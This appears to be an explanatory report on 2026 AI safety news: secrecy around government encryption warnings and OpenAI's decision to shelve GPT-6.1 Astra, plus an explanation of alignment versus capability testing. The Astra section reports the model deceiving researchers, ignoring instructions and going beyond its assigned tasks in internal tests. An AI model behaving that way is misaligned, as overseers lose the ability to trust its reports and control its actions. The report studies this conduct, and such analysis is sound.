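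In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticises the secrecy. NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, published one statement without technical details, and he understands that the experts who know more have had to promise silence. Everyone else had to guess which systems were at risk. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report that the conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets by the end of the week.

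The companies had a good reason not to name the algorithm, because doing so would tell attackers where to look. But an organisation that doesn't know which of its systems are affected can't decide which to replace first. The general advice to switch was at least fairly safe, because organisations already needed to switch to prepare for quantum computers. Even if the weaknesses had turned out to be harmless, most of the money would have been spent early rather than wasted. A false alarm about biology might lead a developer to block legitimate medical research, with less benefit to offset the harm.

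### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. According to press reports summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

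Those were alignment tests, in which the tester gives a model an ordinary task with an opportunity to misbehave and counts how often it does so without being asked. In a capability test, the tester asks for the dangerous action and helps the model do its best, and a single verified success can be enough to show that the model is capable of it.

A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other. An obedient model with expert knowledge of biology might help a murderer without ever deceiving its user, while a deceptive model with little ability might do no serious damage. A model that is both deceptive and capable is more dangerous than a model that is only one of these, and GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

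The results also require different safeguards. OpenAI could release the earlier Astra model, despite its "critical" hacking abilities, by limiting the strongest of them to users it trusted. Vetting users gives much less protection against a model that deceives the people it works for, which may be why OpenAI held back the later model instead of releasing it with restrictions.
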